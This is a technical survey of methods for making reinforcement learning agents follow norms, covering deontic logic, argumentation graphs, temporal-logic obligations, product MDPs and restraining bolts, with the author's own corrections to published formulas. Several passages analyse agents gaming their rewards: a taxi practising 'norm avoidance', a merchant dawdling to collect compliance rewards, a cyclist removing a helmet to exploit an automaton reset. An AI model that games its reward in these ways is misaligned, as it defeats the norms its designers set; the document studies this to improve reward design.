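The default in the first line spares a merchant that does nothing harmful from having to prove its innocence. Suppose the merchant has wood in its pack, stands at another piece and picks it up. Two strict rules lead from the action to ¬env, which overrides the default. The duty to be environmentally friendly still stands, so picking up the wood is a violation. If the pack contains no wood, the permission makes an exception. ClassifyActions therefore records "pickup" as prohibited only where at_wood and has_wood are both true, and the formula is:

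G(at_wood ∧ has_wood → ¬(at_wood ∧ X at_collected))

The best path that satisfies this formula brings exactly one piece of wood to market, which is the intended result. The merchant still cuts wood that it isn't allowed to take, because cutting earns a small reward and these norms don't forbid it. In the second version, cutting down a tree also counts as deforestation, and permission to pick up wood implies permission to cut it. The best path then takes wood from one tree and leaves the others standing. Both paths match those of an agent under the normative supervisor.

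Neufeld and colleagues chose the best compliant paths by hand instead of having an agent learn them from the formulas, because the tool they wanted to use for enforcement was still under development. The case study therefore shows that the formulas pick out sensible behaviour on one small map, but it does not test how well an agent would learn that behaviour.

To ban the cutting, the second version adds this formula:

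G(at_tree ∧ has_wood → ¬(at_tree ∧ X at_wood))

This formula also forbids walking from a tree to loose wood in the next cell, even though that breaks no rule. In a narrow forest, that cell might be the only way to the market. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge the problem and claim no general guarantee for ClassifyActions. Their map had no loose wood at the start, so the agreement with the supervisor's paths does not test for this error.

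### An error in the published formula

The paper does claim a guarantee for FindBadStates. Theorem 2 states that Φ is a compliance specification for any labelled MDP, as long as AP covers the terms of the norms. The theorem does not hold for the formula as printed. The counterexamples and the repair below come from this report, not the paper.

Suppose AP = {speeding, emergency}, and the rules are a ban on speeding and a stronger permission to speed in an emergency. Missing labels count as false. FindBadStates then finds one bad label set, {speeding}, so Φ is G(¬speeding). This formula forbids all speeding, even in an emergency, because it includes only the propositions in the bad set and so leaves out "emergency".

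| Label set | Under the norms | Under Φ | Under the repaired formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | Compliant | Allowed | Allowed |
| {emergency} | Compliant | Allowed | Allowed |
| {speeding} | Violation | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| {speeding, emergency} | Compliant | Forbidden | Allowed |

The error is in the second half of the proof. Neufeld and colleagues first show, correctly, that if the agent breaks a norm in some state, the label set of that state is on the bad list and Φ is false. They then argue that if Φ is false, the label set of some state must be on the bad list. This does not follow, because Φ is false whenever a label set contains every label in a bad set, even if it also contains others. Φ is therefore false whenever the agent breaks a norm, but it can also be false when the agent has broken none.

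The problem also affects norms other than exceptions. For the duty to wear a helmet while cycling, with AP = {cycling, helmet}, the only bad label set is {cycling}, so Φ is G(¬cycling), which bans cycling altogether. Earlier in the same paper, Neufeld and colleagues correctly translate a single obligation O(p|q) as G(q → p), which here means "always, if cycling, then helmet". An unconditional duty to wear a helmet also makes the empty set bad, and since an empty list of conditions is always true, no path can satisfy Φ.

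The repair is to name the absent propositions as well:

Φ′ = ⋀ G(¬(⋀Γ ∧ every proposition in AP but not in Γ is false)), with one G for each bad label set Γ

The outer bracket now describes exactly one label set, so Φ′ is false only if the agent enters a state whose label set is on the bad list. The second half of the proof then holds. In the speeding example, Φ′ becomes G(¬(speeding ∧ ¬emergency)), which means that whenever the agent is speeding, there is an emergency. In the cycling example, it becomes the formula that Neufeld and colleagues themselves give. The formulas for mandatory and prohibited actions need the same change.

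The error does not show up in the merchant's norms, because their exception depends on has_wood being absent, and adding a label never excuses the merchant. It would show up if a felling permit, labelled has_permit, allowed the merchant to take a second piece, because the printed formula would still forbid it. Naming only the present labels also does no harm in the norms about dangerous areas, because every label set that contains at_danger is bad.

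The error comes only from the translation into a formula. A program that gives the prover the agent's complete label set at each step, and counts missing labels as false, reaches the right verdict on the speeding driver. Two other designs also check the complete label set as it occurs, and neither uses defeasible deontic logic.

### Labels as reasons

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, treat labels as morally relevant facts that can be reasons for an obligation. In their example, an agent has to carry a parcel across a narrow bridge. People wander about, and some fall into the water, where they drown unless somebody pulls them out. If the agent steps onto a part of the bridge where a person is standing, it pushes that person in. The label B means that a person is on the bridge, and D means that somebody is drowning. Under the agent's two rules, B is a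 reason to wait and D is a reason to rescue.

Sometimes both labels hold and the person on the bridge blocks the way to the person in the water. To detect such a conflict, the program needs a list of the actions that can begin each course of conduct. A rescue must begin with a step onto the bridge, while waiting allows any action except that step. No action is on both lists, so the program adds the fact that the agent cannot both wait and rescue.

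It then applies the philosopher John Horty's logic of reasons. A rule is binding if its condition holds, its conclusion does not contradict the facts combined with the conclusions of the rules the agent has adopted, and no stronger rule whose condition holds opposes it. A set of rules is acceptable if it contains exactly the rules that are binding once the agent has adopted that set. If rescue outranks waiting, the only acceptable set contains the rescue rule alone. Without a ranking there are two acceptable sets, one for each rule, and the agent picks one at random. In defeasible deontic logic, an unranked conflict would instead leave the agent with neither duty.

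A "moral judge", either a person or a program, corrects the agent after a mistake. If the agent waits while somebody drowns, the judge replies with the duty the agent neglected (rescue) and the reason for it (somebody was drowning). The agent adds this rule if it doesn't have it yet and ranks it above the rules it just followed. The agent starts with no rules, whereas the designer has to write Neufeld's norms in advance.

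Baum and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how many corrections an agent would need before its rules settled. After a correction, the new ranking applies to every later conflict between the same two rules, even if the judge would disagree with it in some of those cases. If there are two judges, one could rank rescue above waiting and the other could rank waiting above rescue, and Horty's logic does not allow both rankings at once. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work and plan to use a program with fixed rules as the judge in a first version.

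For each state, the designer must also list the actions that can begin each course of conduct. This list can be too permissive. If it includes the first steps of long detours, an agent could circle the drowning person indefinitely and still pass the judge's test at every step, because each step could begin a rescue.

### Arguments between stakeholders

Alcaraz allows several parties to disagree about when a norm applies, whereas Baum and colleagues' agent has a single set of reasons. His architecture, π-NoCCHIO, models each stakeholder as an avatar. An avatar consists of constitutive norms, which turn facts into arguments, and a list of which arguments attack which. The norm itself is one of the arguments. An exception attacks the norm, and an exception to the exception attacks the exception.

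For each norm, the program goes through four steps:

1. It derives each avatar's arguments from the facts in the current state.
2. It puts all the arguments and attacks into one graph.
3. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeats this with what is left. The accepted arguments form the "grounded extension". If the norm is still undecided, a ranking of the stakeholders can break the tie, and if that fails too, the program rejects the norm.
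4. It returns −1 if it has accepted the norm and the agent has not complied, and 0 otherwise.

Alcaraz's worked example is a taxi that has stopped on a city road next to an almost empty car park. The norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar argues that the vehicle is a taxi, which attacks the norm. The avatar for law enforcement replies that there is a parking space nearby, which attacks the company's argument. Nothing attacks the reply, so the program accepts it, rejects the taxi exception and accepts the norm, which means the taxi has violated the norm. Without the car park, the exception would succeed and the same stop would be legal. The company's avatar can also attack its own exception, because an off-duty taxi doesn't need to stop for customers.

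The agent learns two Q-functions, one for reward and one for expected violations. It finds the actions with the fewest expected violations, then takes the one with the highest reward among them. After training it no longer needs the avatars, so the designer can remove them and keep the stakeholders' arguments private. Investigators could reconnect the avatars after an accident to find out which norms applied.

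Alcaraz tested the design on a ten-by-ten grid of road, pavement and wall cells. The taxi chooses a direction and a speed, slow or fast, and has 60 steps to collect a passenger and deliver them to a building for a reward of 100. The penalty is 1 for a slow step, 0.5 for a fast step and 10 for hitting a wall. One passenger waits on the road and the other at a parking spot. Collecting the one at the parking spot carries a penalty of 5, which represents the time the customer needs to walk there. Three norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. Lateness, defined as having a passenger on board in the evening, can excuse speeding except in the city.

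He compared a strict agent, which always minimises expected violations first, with a tolerant one, which accepts expected violations up to a set margin above the minimum if the reward is higher. In the first two environments, each agent trained for two million steps, which took about ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

| Environment | What is different | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | Basic version | Reward of 77 out of a possible 79, no violations |
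| Taxi-B | Time is free until pickup, which earns 50 on the road or 45 at the parking spot | The maximum of 140.5, no violations |
| Taxi-C | In 10% of cases, the speeding ban applies despite an exception | The agent complied, also when the ban was forced |
| Taxi-D | A short cut over one pavement cell | The strict agent stayed on the road, the tolerant one took the short cut with one violation |

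In Taxi-A, the taxi is off duty in the morning. The agent cannot tell exactly when morning ends, so it takes a step back instead of picking up its passenger, which accounts for the two missing points. In Taxi-B, the average reward fell early in training as the agent learned not to pick up the passenger on the road, and recovered once the agent found the passenger at the parking spot. The trained agent also waited until evening to pick anybody up, because it could then drive fast. Alcaraz calls this behaviour norm avoidance.

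These results show that an agent can learn to follow the program's verdicts on a small map while losing little reward. They are weaker evidence on whether argumentation is a good way to reach those verdicts, because the graphs had at most four arguments, Alcaraz wrote all of them himself, and he did not compare the agent with one that had the same exceptions written as ranked rules. He judged the final behaviour from a separate run after training and gives no reward figures for Taxi-C or Taxi-D.

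The method scales better than a search through all label sets, because it judges only the states that the agent visits. Alcaraz reports that a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks takes 6 milliseconds on average. At that speed, judging one norm with a graph of that size at each of two million training steps would take about three hours and 20 minutes.

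## Rules that depend on history

The hospital's rule forbids an agent from leaving without a report if a patient has woken. When the agent reaches the door, the state is the same whether or not a patient woke earlier. Theorem provers, moral judges and argument graphs can assess a single state, but they can't check this rule from that state alone.

Under the Markov property, the robot's next state depends only on its current state and action, but what the robot ought to do can still depend on its past. The two runs differ in their traces, which are ∅, {woke}, ∅ and ∅, ∅, ∅ on arrival at the door. A rule that depends on history is therefore a rule about traces.

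### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for such rules. A formula is true or false at a given step of a trace. It combines atomic propositions with "not", "and", "or" and "if", and with operators that refer to later steps:

| Formula | Name | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | Next | φ is true at the next step |
| G φ | Always | φ is true now and at every later step |
| ◇ φ | Eventually | φ is true now or at some later step |
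| φ U ψ | Until | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that |
| φ R ψ | Release | ψ is true up to and including the step at which φ becomes true, or always if φ never does |

Many authors write F for "eventually", but F also stands for prohibitions, so ◇ avoids confusion. The R in the last row is an operator between two formulas, not the reward function. X and U are enough to define the other three operators: ◇φ is "true U φ", Gφ is ¬◇¬φ, and φ R ψ is ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ).

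LTL describes infinite traces. LTLf has the same operators but describes finite traces, which suits a robot whose runs end. "Always" then means "until the end of the run", and "eventually" means "before the run is over". The last step has no successor, so X φ is false there whatever φ is. If a rule requires a driver to stop one step after seeing a red light, a run that ends on the step when the driver sees the light breaks the rule.

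### Three kinds of obligation

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) translates three kinds of obligation into LTLf. A punctual obligation requires p at the moment its condition q holds. A maintenance obligation requires p at every step from a trigger q to a deadline d, while an achievement obligation requires p at least once before d.

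| Obligation | Compliance specification | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | G(q → p) | ◇(q ∧ ¬p) |
| Maintenance | G(q → (d R p)) | ◇(q ∧ (¬d U ¬p)) |
| Achievement | G(q → (p R ¬d)) | ◇(q ∧ (¬p U d)) |

Each violation specification is the negation of the compliance specification beside it. In the last row, "not always" becomes "at some point not", which gives ◇(q ∧ ¬(p R ¬d)). By the definition of release, ¬(p R ¬d) is the same as ¬p U d, which means that the deadline d arrives and p has not held at any point before it.

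The choice between the first two rows depends on the labels. If "cycling" is true for the whole ride, the punctual formula G(cycling → helmet) covers the duty to wear a helmet. If the labels mark only when the rider gets on and off, the designer needs the maintenance formula G(mount → (dismount R helmet)).

For the hospital's rule, the trigger is woke, the duty is report and the deadline is exit:

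Compliance: G(woke → (report R ¬exit))

Violation: ◇(woke ∧ (¬report U exit))

The formula settles several questions that the English sentence leaves open. The report has to come at an earlier step than the exit, so if one label set contains both, the report is too late. One report covers every waking before it, so a hospital that wants a separate report for each patient needs a different formula. The robot commits no violation until it leaves, so it could put off the report indefinitely if it had a way to wait at the door. A designer can prevent that with an earlier deadline, such as ten minutes after the waking.

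Neufeld and colleagues tested an achievement obligation that required their merchant to reach the market before sunset after starting from home. After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant took a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time. The result covers only one path on one map, but it shows an agent giving up reward to meet a deadline that no state label could express.

### An automaton for the hospital's rule

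To apply the rule during a run, a program needs some memory of the past, but not the whole trace. At the door, it only needs to have stored whether the robot still has to report. A deterministic finite automaton stores this kind of summary. It has a set of states Z, a starting state z₀, a set of accepting states and a transition function δ, which takes the current state and a label set and returns the next state. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton, which ends in an accepting state exactly when the trace satisfies the formula.

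The automaton for the hospital's violation specification has three states: "clear" (no duty pending), "pending" and "violated". It starts in "clear", and only "violated" is accepting.

| Current state | ∅ | {woke} | {report} | {exit} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | pending | clear | clear |
| pending | pending | pending | clear | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

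On the trace ∅, {woke}, ∅, {exit}, the automaton goes through the states clear, pending, pending and violated. If a successful report comes before the exit, the automaton returns to clear and stays there.

### The product MDP

The robot can act on this information only if it is part of the robot's state. The product MDP therefore pairs each state s of the world with a state z of the automaton. The actions and their rewards stay the same, and the transition rule is:

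P′((s, z), a, (s′, z′)) = P(s, a, s′) if z′ = δ(z, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

The world state changes with its usual probabilities, and the automaton updates according to the labels of the state the robot enters. Each rule has its own automaton, so with n rules the product state is (s, z₁, …, zₙ). A transition has probability P(s, a, s′) if every automaton updates correctly, and 0 otherwise.

Neufeld and colleagues have the automaton read L(s) ∪ {a} instead, so the labels come from the state the agent is leaving. In the hospital model, that version would miss every violation, because the robot takes no action after reaching "out" and the automaton would never read {exit}. The designer could solve this by adding a dummy action at the end of each run.

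The hospital's product has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs, of which the robot can reach ten. The important change is that "door" has become two states, (door, clear) and (door, pending). This is the split that a designer would otherwise have to make by hand, and it allows a third policy that doesn't exist in the original MDP:

| Policy | Probability of a violation | Expected cost of reporting | Expected reward |
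|---|---|---|---|
| Never report | 0.2 | 0 | 10 |
| Always report | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 1 | 9 |
| Report only when a duty is pending | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.2 | 9.8 |

The third policy is as compliant as the second at a fifth of the cost. A robot without memory could not match this by reporting at random. If it reported in 20 per cent of runs, its average cost would also be 0.2, but it would leave with an unreported waking in 16.4 per cent of runs.

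### Checking a policy and finding the best one

The same product serves two purposes. The first is model checking of a fixed policy. Once the policy has settled every choice, only chance remains, and the product becomes a Markov chain. Let v(s, z) be the probability of a violation from a given pair. It is 1 at (out, violated), 0 at (out, clear), and elsewhere the average over the possible next pairs, weighted by their probabilities. For the third policy:

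v(door, pending) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

v(start, clear) = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.02

The hospital can set a limit for this number, say 5 per cent. In the probabilistic version of LTL that Mao and colleagues use, an MDP satisfies such a limit only if every policy does. The hospital robot's MDP fails because the policy "never report" exceeds the limit, even though the other two policies stay within it.

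The second purpose is to find the most compliant policy. The program works through the same equations but chooses the action with the lowest v at each pair. At (door, pending), leaving gives 1 and reporting gives 0.1, so the robot should report. At (door, clear), both actions give 0, so minimising violations doesn't rule out needless reports, and the designer needs the reward to break the tie.

Rules without an end point require a different kind of automaton. Suppose a patrol robot must return to its charger again and again, written G ◇ charging. No finite part of a run can prove or disprove compliance, so the automaton must accept or reject infinite traces according to which states it visits infinitely often. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) summarise the standard method in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*. The method first finds all product states from which some policy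 satisfies the rule with probability 1. This step depends on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. The method then maximises the probability of reaching one of those states.

### Repeated violations

If the automaton stays in a "violated" state permanently, it registers only the first violation, and the agent receives no further punishment for breaking that rule again. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. For punctual and achievement obligations, it returns to its starting state. For maintenance obligations, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, so each further step in breach counts again. In one of their tests, the norms forbade entering two dangerous areas, but the merchant had to cross one and could avoid the other. They note that without the reset, the merchant would have entered the second area too,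 because the punishment would have been the same either way.

The reset for maintenance obligations has a flaw, as the helmet rule with the labels mount, helmet and dismount shows. Its automaton has two states besides "violated": "not riding" and "riding". If a cyclist gets on without a helmet, the automaton records a violation and goes back to "not riding", even though the ride has started. The cyclist can then ride bareheaded all the way without another violation. A cyclist who sets off with a helmet and takes it off a minute later commits a violation at every step. If that cyclist is still bareheaded when getting off, the automaton goes back to "riding" and keeps recording violations while the cyclist is on foot.

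An agent that benefits from riding without a helmet would learn to take it off before getting on. The fix is to send the automaton to the state it would have reached if the cyclist had worn the helmet, which is "riding" after getting on and "not riding" after getting off. None of the norms in the 2024 case studies is a maintenance obligation, so the tests could not reveal the problem. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) includes the same reset in the transition rule.

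### How large the product becomes

Each rule multiplies the number of product states by the size of its automaton. Ten rules like the hospital's, with three automaton states each, would turn the robot's seven states into 7 × 3¹⁰ = 413,343. If the automata are reset, none stays in "violated", so each of the ten rules needs only "clear" and "pending" and the total falls to 7 × 2¹⁰ = 7,168. A punctual obligation then needs only one state, so any number of such rules adds nothing to the product. However, the product with resets counts violations and no longer records whether at least one has occurred.

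The automaton for a single rule can also be large, and a small change in wording can decide whether the rule is practical. Suppose a nurse must look in on the ward within ten minutes of each waking, and each step takes one minute. The automaton only has to track how long the oldest waking has gone without a visit, which takes 11 states plus "violated". If the nurse must instead look in exactly ten minutes after each waking, the automaton has to record in which of the last ten minutes somebody woke. That takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states plus "violated", and each minute added to the delay doubles the 1,024.

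*Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) describes building automata as computationally intensive and notes that practical examples are typically limited to simple tasks, such as reaching one place while avoiding another. Using an automaton once it is built, however, takes little computation. Neufeld and colleagues store δ as a table, so each training step takes one look-up per rule, whereas their earlier method had to call a theorem prover.

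Brindise and colleagues propose an alternative that does not use the automaton. Their program breaks the formula into a tree of smaller formulas and marks each one as true, false or open (not yet decided) at every step of the run so far. If an agent has to collect two keys, for example, the program shows which key the agent already has, and the order in which the statuses change shows which key it collected first. The computation required is at most proportional to 2ᴸ × T², where L is the height of the tree and T is the length of the run.

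This gives a human reader more detail than the name of an automaton state. It is less convenient as a basis for the robot's decisions, because the record grows with every step, while the hospital's automaton always has three states. The printed algorithm can also be slow to settle whether a formula is true. If a patient wakes and the robot then reports it, the report makes "¬report U exit" false when evaluated from the moment of waking, but the algorithm leaves its status open until the run ends. Brindise and colleagues allow for such delays in their definitions because their aim is tracking, not verification. Their paper presents the method with small worked examples and leaves experiments in reinforcement learning to future work.

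### Learning without the transition probabilities

An agent can learn in the product without knowing P. The program updates the automaton's state as the world's state changes, and Q-learning stores values for pairs (s, z) instead of for states s alone. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses such a product, with a flexible scheme of rewards and discounting, to learn the policy most likely to satisfy an LTL formula.

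Discounting can change which policy is best. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that an ordinary discounted learner assigns a value of γᵏ to a run that first reaches its target at step k, so earlier successes are worth more. With γ = 0.9, a route that succeeds half the time at step 2 is worth 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405, while a route that always succeeds, but only at step 10, is worth 0.349. The learner would choose the first route, although the second is certain to satisfy the rule.

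"Probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning is the usual standard for how much experience an agent needs before anybody can rely on its policy. It requires the learner to very probably have a policy close to the best one after a number of samples that depends only on the size of the MDP and the required precision and confidence. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that this is possible for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps always suffices to decide whether a trace satisfies it. For example, "report at this step or the next" is finitary, but "eventually report" and "never enter the ward" are not.

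Their argument uses two worlds that differ in one respect. In both, the agent starts in a state with two buttons. One button leads to the goal and the other to a dead end, but each works only with a small probability t and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The worlds differ in which button is the good one. Until a button has worked at least once, the agent has no evidence about which world it is in and can only guess. To keep the chance of a bad policy below f, it needs at least this many samples:

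N ≥ log(2f) / log(1 − t)

For f = 5 per cent, that is 22 samples if t = 0.1, about 2,300 if t = 0.001 and 2.3 million if t is one in a million. Since t is unknown and could be even smaller, no number of samples is enough for every world. Yang and colleagues extend this to all other non-finitary formulas by arranging the labels so that satisfying the formula amounts to pressing the right button. They also ran existing learning algorithms on the two-button problem with t between 0.1 and 0.001. The smaller t was, the more samples the algorithms needed to find a near-optimal policy 90 per cent of the time.

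The result is harmless for the hospital robot. Its runs end after at most four actions, so the designer can rewrite the rule as a condition on the first five label sets, which is finitary. A robot whose shifts have no fixed length has no such bound. Switching to LTLf does not provide a bound, because LTLf traces are finite but can be arbitrarily long. Palasamudram and colleagues note that LTLf goals also reduce to reaching certain states, and that no PAC guarantee exists for such goals when the transition probabilities are completely unknown.

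The theorem covers every possible world, including those in which the decisive event is extremely rare. A designer who can rule out such events gets the guarantee back. If every possible transition in the hospital has a probability of at least 0.1, and the robot tries an action 44 times without seeing a particular outcome, the chance that it has missed a possible outcome is below 1 per cent (0.9⁴⁴). The guarantee depends on the assumed minimum, which somebody has to justify from knowledge of the hospital because the samples cannot confirm it.

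Palasamudram and colleagues avoid the assumption by guessing the minimum transition probability. In stage k, their algorithm assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, collects enough samples for that guess, and computes a policy with a tolerance and a failure probability of 1/2ᵏ each. Eventually the guess falls below the true minimum and the tolerance falls below the gap between the best policies and the next best, so any policy within the tolerance is optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some point on every policy the algorithm produces is optimal.

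This result is stronger than convergence in value alone, and the algorithm found optimal policies quickly on standard benchmarks. It does not contradict Yang and colleagues, because the stage at which the policies become optimal depends on the unknown probabilities. An operator deciding whether to deploy the robot therefore cannot tell whether the algorithm has reached that stage.

Rare events also limit how well an inspector can check a policy that somebody else supplies. An inspector who has no model of the world can first learn one, as Mao and colleagues do from recorded inputs and outputs. Their program starts with a tree of all observed histories and merges two histories when the outputs that follow them have similar frequencies. A model checker can then examine the learned model, but the model will lack any transition that never occurred in the records.

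*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies this problem for the claim that a policy reaches its target with probability 1. The proof is a ranking supermartingale, which assigns each state a non-negative number that falls on average by at least a fixed amount per step until the agent reaches the target. For the hospital robot and the target "out", this number can be the expected number of remaining steps. If the robot's policy is to report only pending duties, it is 3.2 at the start, 3 if someone woke and 2 if nobody woke.

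Akshay and colleagues show that, without further knowledge, no procedure can learn or verify such a certificate with a number of samples that depends only on the size of the MDP and the required confidence. If the agent has only a tiny probability of leaving some state, the samples look the same as those from a world in which it stays there forever. If a minimum probability is known, their method learns an approximate model, computes the expected number of steps in that model, and guarantees that the certificate also holds in the real world if the approximation is close enough. In their experiments, certificates often remained valid even when the approximation was less close than the guarantee requires.

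Every run of the hospital robot ends within four actions, which makes the inspector's task much easier. The inspector can let the robot cross the ward repeatedly and count the unreported wakings. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 runs are enough to estimate the probability of a violation to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the transition probabilities are.

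## Turning violations into penalties

The hospital can measure how its robot behaves by counting unreported wakings, but the count doesn't affect what the robot does. A learning agent responds only to reward, so a violation has to change the reward. However, the robot's duty to report depends on the past, while an MDP's reward function depends only on the current state and action.

### Rewards that depend on history

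Researchers call a reward that depends on earlier steps non-Markovian. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), give the example of a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee, but only if somebody has asked for it. They attach each reward to a formula in a temporal logic that looks backwards, with operators such as "previously", "once in the past" and "since". After every step, the agent receives the rewards of all the formulas that are true of the history so far:

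R(s₀, …, sₙ) = sum of rᵢ over every formula φᵢ that is true of s₀, …, sₙ

The formulas refer to the past because a reward should depend on what has already happened. They can also make fine distinctions. Suppose r₁ is given for coffee that arrives one step after the request, r₂ for coffee that arrives within two steps, and r₃ for coffee that arrives within three. Delivery in one step then earns all three rewards, while delivery in three steps earns only r₃.

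Standard planning methods cannot handle such rewards directly, because they assign each state a value regardless of how the agent got there. Bacchus and colleagues therefore add the relevant history to each state. If a reward is due when Q holds now and P held two steps ago, their method turns the four combinations of P and Q into twelve states. In *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018) instead use an automaton for each formula, which gives the product MDP.

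An optimal policy for the product is also optimal for the original process with its history-dependent rewards. Because the automaton is deterministic, each history of the original process matches exactly one history of the product that begins in the automaton's starting state. The two histories have the same probability and earn the same rewards, so every policy for one process, even one that depends on the whole past, has a counterpart in the other with the same expected total reward. In the product, rewards depend only on the current step, so some policy that depends only on the current pair (s, z) does at least as well as any policy that uses more of the history. The agent can follow that policy in the original process by keeping track of z, with no other memory.

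Brafman and colleagues also use LDLf, a richer language than LTLf that adds patterns of sequence and repetition. In one of their examples, a physician should repeatedly check a patient and then update the record, and should upload the records from time to time and always at the end. One short LDLf formula expresses this, which would take five conditions in LTLf. Each formula has its own automaton, so a designer can add a reward without changing the existing automata.

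### The restraining bolt

De Giacomo and colleagues built their restraining bolt on this result. The name comes from *Star Wars*, where owners fit droids with a device that limits what they can do. In reinforcement learning, a bolt consists of a labelling function and a list of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ), each with a temporal formula and the reward for satisfying it. The agent keeps its own reward R and receives the bolt's rewards on top:

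R′ = R(s, a, s′) + sum of rᵢ over every i whose automaton is in an accepting state after the step

The bolt sends the agent these rewards and the current states of the automata, but not the labels, so it can work with different agents. De Giacomo and colleagues tested one bolt on two agents that play *Breakout*, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball to remove bricks. One agent could only move the paddle, while the other could also fire at the bricks. The bolt required both to clear the columns from left to right, and each learned its own way of doing so. The robot that serves drinks at a party took about a minute of simulation to learn a policy that satisfied its rule.

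De Giacomo and colleagues state that the agent can learn an optimal policy from its own features and the states of the automata. One step of the proof holds only if, given those features and states, the hidden facts do not help to predict what happens next. If the guests swapped seats at random, whether serving beer at a table broke the rule would depend on who was sitting there, but the robot would see the same features and automaton states either way. This problem does not arise in the experiment, where the guests sit in fixed places, or in the hospital, where the labels are a function of the robot's own state.

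Even an optimal policy may break the rule, because the rule may be impossible to follow or the agent may earn more by ignoring the bolt. De Giacomo and colleagues say that the bolt requires information about the order of magnitude of the agent's own rewards, but they leave the choice of a suitable scale outside the scope of their paper.

### Why rewarding compliance makes agents loiter

A reward for good behaviour can also be too large. Bacchus and colleagues had already noticed that if a formula assigns a reward of r to every state where a goal holds, the agent collects more reward the longer it stays in those states. A designer who wants the goal achieved once must reward only the first such state.

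Conditional norms create the same incentive, though less obviously. The compliance specification G(q → p) holds for any history in which q has never occurred, so its automaton starts in an accepting state and stays there until the agent violates the norm. A bolt with this formula therefore rewards the agent at every step before the first violation.

The hospital robot is a small example of this effect. Suppose the bolt gives it a reward of r after every step at which it is still compliant. If nobody woke, leaving at once is worth 10 + r, and reporting first is worth 9 + 2r because the run lasts one step longer. The robot therefore reports unnecessarily if r is above 1. If somebody did wake, leaving at once is worth 10 and reporting first is worth 9 + 1.9r, so the robot reports only if r is above 0.53. The designer has to choose r between 0.53 and 1.

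Neufeld and colleagues argued in 2024 that sometimes no value works. In their example, the merchant starts in a dangerous area, with a rock, a tree and the market ahead of it. It earns 50 for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it unloads at the market. The norm forbids extracting wood from trees, and the bolt pays r for every step at which the merchant has complied. They compare three policies:

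- Obey: fight the bandits, extract only ore and take it to market.
- Cut: do the same, but extract wood as well.
- Stay: keep trying to escape from the bandits, which never works, until the damage reaches its maximum after 15 attempts and costs 50.

According to the paper, the policies have these values:

V(obey) = 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹)

V(cut) = 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴

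V(stay) = r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵

Obeying beats cutting if r > 50 + 100γ⁶. With γ = 0.9, that means r > 103.14. Obeying beats staying if

r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴))

which comes to r < 59.99. No number is above 103.14 and below 59.99, so Neufeld and colleagues conclude that the bolt cannot make this merchant both obey the norm and finish its task.

The first bound is wrong for the bolt as they define it. (This check and the calculations that follow from it are this report's own.) The term −rγ⁴ means that cutting the tree costs the merchant one step's reward. But a formula that begins with "always" stays false once something has made it false, so its automaton never returns to an accepting state. The merchant loses the reward for that step and for the five after it:

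r(γ⁴ + γ⁵ + … + γ⁹) > 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰

This gives r > 103.14 / 4.69, or about 22.0. The published figure would be right if the automaton restarted after each violation, but the paper introduces restarts only later, as part of the remedy. Obeying is the best of the three policies for any r between 22.0 and 59.99. Above about 60, staying with the bandits is still better for the merchant.

However, the merchant has a fourth option. It can fail to escape up to 14 times, collect r each time, and then fight its way out and finish the task without cutting the tree. (The state must include the damage so far, or the process would not be Markovian, so a policy can depend on it.) Each step of delay adds one more payment from the bolt and multiplies the value of the task by 0.9. Delay pays as soon as

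r > (1 − γ)(50γ⁻⁸ + 100)

or about 21.6. This is just below the 22.0 that the merchant needs before it will leave the tree alone. With r = 40, the totals are:

| Policy | From the task | From the bolt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 75.4 | 260.5 | 335.9 |
| Cut | 143.0 | 137.6 | 280.6 |
| Stay | −10.3 | 317.6 | 307.3 |
| Delay for 14 steps, then obey | 17.2 | 368.1 | 385.3 |

So the paper's conclusion holds, but for a different reason. If r is at most 21.6, the merchant cuts the tree, and if r is higher, the merchant dawdles. But a small change in γ, to 0.89, would make prompt obedience the best of the four policies for any r between 21.8 and 25.0. Neufeld and colleagues point out that a designer may not be free to change γ, because it may already have been tuned for the main task. They also saw the problem in practice, when merchants trained with compliance rewards got stuck in cycles.

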